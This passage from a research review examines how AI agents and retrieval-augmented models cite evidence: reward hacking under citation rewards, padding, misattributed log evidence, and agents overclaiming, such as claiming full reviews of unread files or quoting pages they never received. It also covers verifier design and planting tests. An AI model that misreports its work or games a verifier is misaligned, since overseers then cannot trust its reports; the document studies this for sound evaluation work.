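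Goyal looked for signs of reward hacking and found none of the obvious ones. The model did not attach four or more citations to a single sentence, and it did not reuse a few safe references across many questions.

But this reward gave the model no reason to pad. Its first part is divided by the number of references, so if each reference has a probability p of being real, that part averages 3p − 2 however long the list is. Only a higher p raises this average. The absence of padding is therefore expected, and it doesn't show that models avoid padding when more citations raise the reward.

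The formula also left an exploit that the model didn't find. The model's average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so an answer without any references, which scored a fixed −1, would have beaten both. Goyal intended that fixed score to remove the advantage of citing nothing, but it didn't at this level of fabrication. Perhaps the model almost always included references during training, so there were too few answers without them to reinforce. Attaching the same real paper to every sentence of every answer would have scored a perfect 1. A clean audit after one run of about a thousand questions is therefore weak evidence that the reward prevents padding, because the model may not have tried it.

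The model showed some signs of learning to satisfy the check without helping the reader. On a question about how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study of that subject, while the trained model cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal picked this example because the reward fell most on that question, so it doesn't establish how common the problem was. Training could plausibly have this effect, though, because a model is more likely to remember a famous paper correctly, and the reward didn't depend on relevance.

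The share of references with a DOI, an identifier that links directly to a paper, fell from 54% to 14%. Goyal sees this as greater care, since many of the DOIs had been wrong. Leaving out DOIs also removed one way a reference could fail the check and made the real papers slower to find.

### Rewards based on how an answer looks

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward that combined the number of citations, the density of legal language and the length of the response. They tested it on 320 yes-or-no questions about law. Accuracy fell from 0.500 before training to 0.072 afterwards because the share of questions the model answered in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. By their measure, 89.3% of the trained model's citations were implausible, and many were slightly altered names of real landmark cases.

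When the model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, up from 55.6%. Sahoo and Shenk take this as a sign that it could still reason but had learned to avoid committing itself. The later figure rests on about 35 answers, so the improvement could easily be chance. A model that rambled past the point where it should have answered would produce similar numbers. Whichever explanation is right, the reward did not penalise a missing answer, and Sahoo and Shenk prove that avoiding an answer is the best response to such rewards. The experiment can't show how much of the change the citation count caused, because the other two features pushed the model in the same direction.

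Ordinary training may have a similar effect, even though developers don't usually set out to reward long lists of citations. Naboulsi compared models at successive stages of training. On questions about obscure but real works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% before assistant training to 56.7% at the end.

Most of that rise had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model imitates example answers and receives no reward, so rewards alone don't easily explain it. The number of citations also rose sharply at that stage, then rose by another 53% to 75% in the three model families when the developers trained on people's or models' preferences between answers. It hardly changed in the final stage. This pattern fits the idea that preferences favour longer citation lists, but the stages also differ in their data and in other ways.

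Naboulsi's strongest result comes from changing only the prompt. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated chance of a fabricated citation in the assistant-trained models rose from 34% to 74%. A prompt that asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources raised it by much less. Some of the increase occurs because an answer with more citations has more chances to include a fabricated one. In a larger set of 15 models, the effect of the prompt shrank considerably but did not disappear when Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations.

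A model that simply tries to follow instructions would also invent citations when told to cite without being able to look anything up. Naboulsi therefore concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that testing it would require changing the reward during training. His study also provides little evidence about misattribution. He had planned to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the judge never used that category.

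During training, an agent can also learn to exploit weaknesses in a judge that the judge's designers did not anticipate. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained on search tasks using a verifier with a model judge. The agent learned to produce outputs that overwhelmed the judge, which then passed answers containing no useful information. Adding a general check on the style of the output stopped this. The case did not involve citations, but a very long list of log entries could confuse a judge too.

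### From rule explanations to agent logs

The experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues is the best guide to what would happen with log citations, but its setup was different. The models were small, and they explained a decision someone else had made, with all the relevant facts in front of them, rather than reporting on long tasks of their own. Research on search agents, including work on agents that make tool calls without using the results, is closer in some respects, but it doesn't test whether models pad log citations when trained against checks either.

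Some differences suggest that padding would be a bigger problem in agent reports. A model explaining an access decision has ten features to choose from and has to fit each one into a few sentences. A coding agent may have 59 log entries and can cite them all with a range such as "E1 to E59".

But the log's length helps the trainer if the reward includes precision. If two entries out of 59 support a claim, citing the whole log gives a precision of 0.03 and an F1 of about 0.07, so crude padding would be much easier to detect with F1 than it was on the small access policies.

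A trainer can apply the selection-error test to agent reports on a small scale. In the parser example, the careful report is clearly the best of the three, so a good verifier should rank it above both the padded and misattributed reports. A presence check ties in both comparisons, which gives a selection error of 0.5. Counting citations also gives 0.5, because it wrongly ranks the padded report above the careful one but correctly ranks the misattributed report last. F1 with the lenient judge described earlier ranks the careful report above the padded one but ties it with the misattributed one, which gives a selection error of 0.25.

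Presence checks and citation counts therefore get the same score here, although they would probably have very different effects in training. The ties from presence checks would teach the agent little, while the wrong rankings from citation counts would teach it to pad. A trainer who uses this test should record ties and wrong rankings separately. The test set should also include misattributed reports, because the lenient judge would get a perfect score if it contained only padded and careful ones.

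## How often do agent reports cite real evidence that does not fit the claim?

Misattribution is common enough in ordinary use to belong in such a test set. Yang and colleagues found that 37.24% of a sample of coding agents' reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Among errors that agents admitted after a user objected, between 27% and 31% involved a real action or check that did not establish what the report said. The two figures describe different samples, so multiplying them would not give the share of all reports with this fault. Neither figure counts citations to log entries, which nobody seems to have measured in real work.

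### Real evidence among admitted errors

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. An earlier study had marked these passages as inaccurate self-reports. They kept a case only if the user had challenged the claim and the agent had then conceded the point or corrected the claim, which left 395 claims. They compared each claim with the session's records and set aside 56 that the records could not settle. They sorted the other 339 into eleven types in four categories.

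| Error | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| – including an intermediate result used as proof of a working feature | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% |
| – including misreported check outcomes | 21 | 6.2% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% |

Misattributed evidence most closely matches the misattributed report on the parser fix. The agent credited work or results to the wrong object in 13 of the 28 claims and to the wrong version in 12. In the other 3, it named the wrong source for a piece of information. One agent pushed a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR". A pull request (PR) is a set of changes proposed for merging, and this one had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix.

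The 56 claims based on intermediate results also had real evidence behind them. In one session, a user reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to a setup routine and said that this ensured the tables would exist. But the routine discarded every database instruction because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after a restart. A citation to the agent's edit would show that it had added the calls, but not that the tables existed.

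Adding the 21 misreported check outcomes gives 105 labels in which real evidence falls short of the claim. Some claims have more than one label, but the whole set has only 13 more labels than claims, so these 105 labels cover at least 92 claims. That gives the range of 27% to 31%. The true share could be higher, because many of the other overstated claims also appeared next to passing tests.

The "deployed and healthy" report (r4587 in the study) relied on a health result for an older commit, or saved version of the code. To find the error, a verifier has to compare the commit in the health result with the commit in the push, just as it has to compare E4 with E6 in the parser example. A program could make this comparison if the report had to name the version each claim concerns, as Yang and colleagues recommend.

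In r6827, the agent ran a linter called Biome and filtered its output down to one line: "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent then reported "All clean." The line shows that Biome ran and changed nothing, but not whether the files had errors. A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages. A verifier would need to know how Biome reports problems or run it again without the filter, because comparing entries would not have helped.

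This second case also shows how an agent can influence a log that it doesn't write. The scaffold recorded the output accurately, but the agent had chosen a command that hid any lines that might contradict its claim. The agent may have chosen it only to shorten the output. But an agent rewarded for citing favourable entries could learn to produce them in the same way, and checking that the entries are authentic would not detect this.

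Starting from admitted errors skews the mix of error types. A claim enters this sample only if a user noticed the problem and objected, and the agent gave way. Users easily notice overstated success because the feature fails when they try it, which may partly explain why that category is so large. They have much less reason to object when the agent cites a passing test on the wrong version, so 8.3% is probably too low as a share of all errors. Agents may also give in to users who are wrong, but that should matter less because the researchers checked each claim against the records instead of relying on the admission.

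### How common such claims are in ordinary reports

To avoid this bias, Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and took one complete report from each where they could, which gave them 435 work reports. One author compared each report with the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond them. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

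The study found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. This could be an underestimate, because some claims remained unresolved and others were never listed for checking. The sessions also came from developers who chose to publish them, and commercial projects may differ. The study doesn't break the unfaithful claims down by type, so there is still no figure for how often ordinary reports misattribute evidence.

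Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from the same collection and matched them to logged actions, using fixed rules where possible and a small Claude Haiku model for the rest. They found no support for 35.3% of the claims. The corresponding share in Yang and colleagues' sample is about 21%, based on their detector's published scores. The percentages rest on different definitions, because Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count any claim with no matching action as unsupported, while Yang and colleagues require a contradiction or an identifiable overstatement.

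Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from their 35.3% figure because the model failed a check against human judgement. It marked 67% of 99 claims as supported, while a person reading the same logs marked 36%. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected 7 that the person accepted. Deciding whether a logged action supports a claim was evidently much harder than listing the features cited in access-rule explanations, which a model from the same family had done well enough for use in training.

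Some of the claims the person rejected had related log entries. One agent said it had pushed its changes, but the log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files. Another said it had created a pull request, but it had only inspected an automated test run and read some configuration files. An agent required to cite something could easily cite these entries, which would look relevant to anyone who knew roughly what the claim was about.

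### Can a program find them?

Yang and colleagues built a detector, FaithDetector, that did much better. It gives GPT-6 Astra the full report and the log up to when the report was written. The model picks out the checkable claims and compares each with the log, guided by the four categories of error. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant excerpts and a reason. The baseline uses the same model, report and log, but its prompt is only "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

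The evaluation covered 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Recall on unfaithful claims | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision on unfaithful claims | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

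Here precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the method flagged. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. FaithDetector scored 88.91% on unfaithful claims and 97.21% on faithful ones, so its macro-F1 of 93.06% somewhat overstates how well it detects unfaithful claims, which are the errors a trainer cares about.

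In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this and the baseline did not. In another, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent beforehand, and the command, which normally creates it, had succeeded. FaithDetector still flagged the claim because no later log entry confirmed that the file existed. If a training reward relied on such verdicts, the agent might learn to run pointless confirmations or to omit true claims.

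The baseline was fairly weak. A model asked whether it can find *any* unfaithful claims may stop after one or two, and the scoring treated every claim it didn't mention as accepted. FaithDetector had to check the claims one by one. That difference alone may explain some of the gain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the error categories.

Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector. A false claim that both missed would not count against the recall figure. They warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Training could reinforce claims like the 63 the detector missed, because an agent that happened to make them would get full credit.

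### Accurate statements that mislead

Developers in SWE-chat set their own tasks, which makes it hard to compare agents or to know what a complete job would have involved. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed tasks. The researchers asked twelve models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. Every proprietary model could fit each collection within its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers also planted one to four defects in each collection.

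They then checked the log to see which files each agent had read. The standard was very lenient, since a file counted as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in a tool's output. For incomplete reviews, a model judge decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or explicitly claimed to have read everything.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. They claimed a full review in 52.8% of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The combined rate of misleading reports, counting both false claims and omissions, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 said it had read all 240 proofs in full after opening one.

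Runs that falsely claimed a full review also missed more of the planted defects (58.2%) than runs that touched every file (32.4%). Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their users knew that part of the material was unread.

Most of the explicit overclaims would fail a good support check, because the log shows which files the agent opened. A misleading claim in a report by GPT-5.6-terra is harder to catch. The report said the agent had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the agent, and the agent never opened 85 of the files. The report missed two of the four planted defects, one of them in an unopened file. A citation to the compile command would fully support the sentence, so a verifier that checks each claim literally would find nothing wrong, even though readers will take the sentence to mean that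 the agent reviewed all 221 files.

An agent can also read a file and then misdescribe it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model did so, restating the step in its correct form and claiming to have checked the argument line by line. It seems to have described the proof it expected to find. A citation to that proof would point to the right file and version, and the agent would have read it. A verifier would notice the substitution only by comparing the restated step with the original.

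These rates depend heavily on the tasks. The researchers made the reviews demanding because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the scenarios mainly by testing a Claude Opus model. The judge gave the same verdict eight times out of eight for 91.1% of incomplete runs, but this consistency doesn't establish that its verdicts were right.

The rate also depends on which runs are counted. In a separate experiment, requiring six of the models to delegate parts of the review raised the share of misleading reports among incomplete reviews from 80.7% to 93.8%. But delegation made incomplete reviews much rarer, so the share of all runs with a misleading report fell from 46% to about 31%.

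### When agents cite sources explicitly

The coding studies have to infer which evidence in the logs an agent relied on for a claim, whereas agents that cite published papers make the link explicit. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) collected 4,863 citations from three open-weight models that answered unsolved biomedical questions with access to search tools. Only 0.7% had identifiers that did not resolve. By contrast, lookups failed to confirm most of the references that Naboulsi's models gave from memory. Search tools probably explain much of this difference, since an agent can copy an identifier from its search results. They don't explain all of it, because one of the three models answered without using any tool in 31.3% of cases on the main question set.

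Jeong then had a model read the title and abstract of each cited paper that existed and rate whether it supported the claim. Of these citations, 37.4% were rated as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it, and 15.9% as not supporting it at all. In one answer, a model correctly reported that a Covid vaccine remained about 91% effective and named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to a study of eye disease.

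The 15.9% depends on the judge. A second judge from another model family put it at 10.6%, and a few human checkers without medical expertise also flagged fewer citations than the first judge. Checking full papers instead of abstracts gave 16.1% on a sample of 149, so relying on abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the estimate. The rate also varied between models. The first judge put it at 13.1% for DeepSeek-V4, 20.2% for Qwen3.6 and 56.7% for GLM-5.1, which contributed only 97 of these citations. GLM-5.1 was also the first judge, so it may have flagged too few of its own citations. The second judge put GLM-5.1's rate at 64.9%, although it found fewer wrong papers than the first judge for the other two models.

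The evidence suggests that an agent with working search tools rarely invents a source, but that between a tenth and a sixth of its citations point to the wrong one. It isn't clear whether log citations would be more accurate. An agent has fewer log entries than papers to confuse, but labels such as E4 and E6 are as arbitrary as paper identifiers, and entries from repeated test runs look very similar. Agents can make the same mistake with numbers in the papers they write, by reporting a real value from a different run.

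Jeong also found that about 74% of the papers cited in the benchmark's model-written reference answers did not support the claim, even though nearly all of the identifiers worked. The benchmark doesn't grade against those citations, but a developer who trained a model on such answers would directly teach it to misattribute claims, before any reward was applied.

An agent can also cite the right source for something it never read there. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 runs that had passed agent benchmarks, to see whether the agents had earned the pass. In one run, the agent needed to find an artwork's place in a published list. The page it fetched returned only the article's opening words, but the agent gave the work's position as number 17, added a gallery number, and said, "The article states it directly." It received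 full credit. A citation to the fetched page would have resolved to the right article, but the text the agent received contained neither number.

### What the rates say about learned exploitation

Luo and colleagues concluded that this agent had not earned its pass, but they did not call it reward hacking. Their label for confirmed exploitation requires a concrete way of bypassing or deceiving the evaluation, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a connection to the grade. They found likely fabrication and skipped verification, but no evidence that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grader or that the false statements had produced the pass.

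The reports in SWE-chat would rarely meet such a standard either. Those agents worked for developers, with no grader in the session to exploit. Their habits may still come from earlier training, in which reports that sounded complete scored well, but counting false claims can't establish that.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have led to overclaiming. Evaluators may have rewarded convincing reports because they couldn't tell them apart from finished work. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Claiming to finish would then have earned the same reward as finishing, and the difference would show only on longer tasks. The experiment tests neither explanation. To support the first, they note that OpenAI blamed an earlier model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.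 OpenAI then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admissions of failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Honesty about impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are merely long and tedious.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point to a possible cause that requires no reward for misleading anyone. They compared the order of actions implied by each report with the agent's stated plan and with its log:

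repair index = share of the report's steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but reads it and edits it twice. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose steadily as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.548). Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because a log that lacks the planned steps will often lack the reported ones too. Adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report barely changed the result, though it would not entirely remove this effect. An agent that draws on its plan to write its summary could easily report tests it never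 ran, then cite the nearest real log entry if asked for evidence.

A trainer therefore can't take a high rate of misattribution as a sign that the agent has learned to exploit its verifier, and comparing models does not solve this. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, confirmed reward hacking on one coding benchmark rose from 24% of matched tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Luo and colleagues do not credit the fall to better alignment, because the agents' access to past solutions may have differed between the runs.

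The rates are more useful as a baseline for comparing log citations before and after training under different checks. Nobody has yet published such an experiment.

Even without that experiment, the rates suggest that a presence check could reinforce many faulty citations. Many training methods give a single reward for a whole run. If the run with the unread article had been part of training, its full score would have reinforced "The article states it directly" along with everything else the agent did, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

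## What has been learned from citations that retrieval-augmented models attach after answering?

The log of that run shows what the agent received, but not how it came to write something that wasn't on the page. Researchers have studied this process more closely in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search puts passages in the model's prompt and the model cites them by number. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that copying four words of a model's answer into another passage sometimes made the model cite that passage instead. On one set of questions, this happened for 14% of statements, even though the originally cited passage was still in the prompt.

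### Correct citations that the model did not use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally influenced it. A presence check tests the first condition and a support check tests the second, but neither tests whether the passage influenced the statement.

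Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved passage states that the capital is Berlin, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. A model might read the answer in the first passage and cite it. It might instead remember the answer from training, search for a passage that agrees, and cite the same one. They call the second process post-rationalization. The reader sees identical text in both cases. A model that post-rationalizes carelessly could also cite the nightlife passage because it contains the word "Berlin". A support check would catch that error.

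Some systems attach citations in a separate step after the model has written its answer. Wallat and colleagues consider such citations unfaithful by design, which seems slightly too strong, since the later step could happen to pick the passage the model used. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with citing while writing and found a trade-off between how much of an answer the citations cover and how often they are correct. Retrieval quality mattered most in both approaches.

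Wallat and colleagues also describe a kind of padding that may not lower precision. In their example, a user asks how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations for the word "novel" and three for the title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months", the only fact the user wanted. Many such citations can distort an average. In the parser example, suppose the agent added four trivial claims to the misattributed report, such as "the agent read the issue", each with one correct citation. With a perfect judge, precision and recall would both rise from 2/3 to 6/7, and F1 from 0.67 to 0.86, even though the statement about the full test suite would still be wrong.

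### The planting test

If the text looks the same whether the model used a source to write its answer or attached it afterward, a researcher has to change the model's input and see what happens to the citation. Wallat and colleagues ran a four-step test of this kind on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with sources. They gave the model five passages for each question from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that can be answered from Wikipedia.

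1. The model answers the question with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers look for the phrase in the new answer and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

A bare phrase adds no fact that would support the statement, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it.

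| Passage that received the phrase | How often Command R+ cited it |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 12% |
| Passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The figure for random passages is 116 out of 936. It leaves out the roughly 400 of the original 1,344 cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, but the test shows how easily wording attracts a citation, and the share of unfaithful citations could be higher or lower. It could be lower because a model may have relied on the right passage the first time and still be distracted by the planted phrase the second time. But a model that answers from memory and then picks the best supporting passage would pass, because that passage is still available, so the share could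 also be higher. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption, that the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

Command R+ could also cite several passages for one phrase. In some of these cases, it may have cited the altered passage in addition to its original citation rather than in place of it, which would be closer to padding than to misattribution.

### Subtracting the citations that would have been there anyway

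Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open-weight model, and made it stricter. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so a new citation had to replace the old one. From each sentence, they always took the four consecutive words with the most characters and planted them at the end of the passage. To score the second answer, they found the sentence closest to the original and checked only that sentence's citation.

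One of the researchers' questions was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from the article about him, which says he played the part. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman television episode called "Christmas with the Joker". When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and ran the model again, it gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

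Their main improvement was a control. A raw count of citations to the altered passage includes any that the model would have made without the planted words, so they subtract those:

attributable rate = share of statements citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The results for Natural Questions show how much this can matter.

| Passage that received the words | With the words | Without them | Attributable rate |
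|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 points |
| Taken from another question | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |
| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

For uncited passages, the control citation rate must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picks its most probable next word, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage. For passages from other questions, the researchers had to measure the control rate because they had changed the passage as well as adding words. Without the planted words, the models cited these unrelated passages in only 17 of 7,625 cases across all models and datasets.

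The last row, which counts a citation anywhere in the answer, is the most misleading without a control. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the model had already cited them somewhere, so the rate without planting was 100% by definition. The raw rates of 79% to 90% on the four datasets mostly show that the model kept citing passages it had cited before. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence from which they had copied the planted words, those words had an effect of 10.6 to 19.7 points, although only one dataset had enough questions to estimate it reliably.

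This does not necessarily discredit the 55% for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues say they checked the citation for the selected phrase, which would avoid most of the problem. Their practice of counting only answers that repeated the phrase is harder to defend. Khan and Bhuyan found the four words in 60% to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing, because the model tended to write the same sentence again.

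A further control, adding four unrelated words to the same passage, would have shown whether any edit at the end of a passage attracts citations. The tiny citation rate for unrelated passages suggests, but doesn't establish, that such an effect is small.

The two studies report similar figures for random passages (12% and 10.8%) but very different ones for uncited passages (57% and 14.0%), even though both used Natural Questions. If 60% of answers repeated the planted phrases, counting only repeated phrases could raise 14.0% to about 23%, which explains only part of the gap. The choice of passages may explain more. Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in passages that Command R+ had itself judged relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage the answer had not cited. The models also differ, so neither figure is a general rate for RAG systems.

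A moved citation could also be a reasonable response to the prompt, which told Qwen to answer using only the passages. After planting, the altered passage did contain the words of Qwen's answer. Khan and Bhuyan accept this objection and say they did not check flagged cases by hand to see how often it applies. The objection is weak in the Ledger case, because passage 4 never mentions the film and passage 1 gives the answer. Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who opens passage 4 will find the wording and feel reassured. That is plausible for someone skimming, but a competent support check should reject the citation.

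### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan then asked whether training a model to find correct answers also improves its citations. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three open-weight agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The reward compared the final answer with a reference answer, and R-Search's reward also covered steps in its search, but none of the rewards depended on citations. The table gives the attributable rate for uncited passages.

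| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents showed a measurable improvement. R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 points. Even that result weakened when Khan and Bhuyan planted unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

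The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, a drop that large would halve the rate, so training could have produced a smaller improvement that the experiment missed. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement was impossible because the original rate was only 2.9%. RAGTruth uses web text and produces longer answers, while the other three datasets use Wikipedia, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference matters. Either way, the rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another.

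The comparison has other weaknesses. The agents had learned to search over several turns in their own format, but here they received five fixed passages and had to answer at once. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two rates are partly based on different questions. The comparison also lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. The result shows that these agents were no better at citing in this setting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward or show what happens when an agent chooses its own searches.

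*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined some of the same agents during searches, using a model to judge whether the reasoning after each search properly used the results. On Natural Questions, one version of Search-R1 did so in 68.5% of cases and another in only 24.1%, although both answered about 48% of the questions correctly. An agent can therefore receive nearly the same reward while making much less visible use of its evidence. The judge model read only the written reasoning, so its judgments don't show whether the evidence changed the answer. Adding a reward for properly using search results improved that use without reducing accuracy.

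### What happens inside a model when it cites

The planting test varies the input and observes the output. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the computation between the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked the model simple factual questions, each with a single document. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda," and in the other, it was an unrelated sentence with the same structure. They instructed the model to add a citation only if it used the document.

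They then used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into the other. If copying the values at a certain place makes a citation appear or disappear, that place helps determine whether the model cites. They measured the effect by comparing how likely the model was to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with how likely it was to write a full stop.

Early in the computation, the model connected "Uganda" in the document with "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at the "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. Many components in the middle layers also contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but no component could produce most of it alone.

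The values at the answer word, "Kampala", were not among the most important, as they should have been if the citation depended closely on how the model produced the answer. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a separate process, running alongside answering, may determine whether the model cites, and that this process relies on shallow cues such as matching names.

Further tests fit that idea. Strengthening the identified components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected whether the answers were right. If citing is that separate from answering, training an agent against a check that citations are present might make it cite more without relying more on its evidence, but nobody has tested this.

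The study is weaker evidence that name matching misleads the model. Van Dort and Heuss describe the unrelated sentences as random, so a matching name almost perfectly indicated that the document was relevant. A better test would include a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital. The main experiments also used only one document, so they help explain whether the model cites, but not which passage it chooses. When the researchers strengthened the same components on questions with several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right ones rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. That is a large relative gain, but choosing among documents evidently takes much more than a stronger tendency to cite. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so answering and citing could overlap more than they suggest.

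### When models say what they relied on

Another way to study reliance is to remove the information a model says it used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) had models end each answer with a line naming the information it depended on. They then ran the question four more times without that information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the same answer at most once, and as not influential if it did so at least three times.

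The untrained Qwen3-8B credited a search tool's output in 94% of the cases where it influenced the model's answer, but also in 49% of the cases where it did not. Qwen3-14B did so in 98% and 57%. By contrast, Qwen3-8B never credited a user's suggestion that had changed its answer. Recent frontier models also failed to credit most influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% of them and GPT-6.1-sol 17%. The study did not test the frontier models on tool outputs, so it is unclear whether they also give tools too much credit.

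The Qwen result is the more worrying one for log citations because an agent's log consists largely of tool outputs. A model that reports relying on a tool whether or not it did will often cite log entries it didn't need.

Zhou and colleagues then trained models on the results of these removal tests. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on influential and non-influential information, where chance is 0.50) rose from 0.72 to 0.84 for tool outputs and from 0.49 to 0.86 for user suggestions. Training on suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nobody. Models can therefore learn to report what they relied on more accurately, but the training has to cover the kinds of evidence they will use.

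Research on legal reasoning also distinguishes naming a source from depending on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, asked models to name the legal authority behind a verdict, and the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of cases. When the researchers swapped the authority, the verdict often stayed the same. The samples were small, about 30 cases per model for each comparison, and an unchanged verdict isn't always a fault. In one task, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent and left the surrounding text alone, so a careful reader might well have given the same answer.

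### From passages to log entries

No study here ran the planting test on an agent's log, so the following is an inference. If models choose citations partly by matching words, logs should be harder to cite correctly than encyclopedia passages, because the same words recur in so many log entries.

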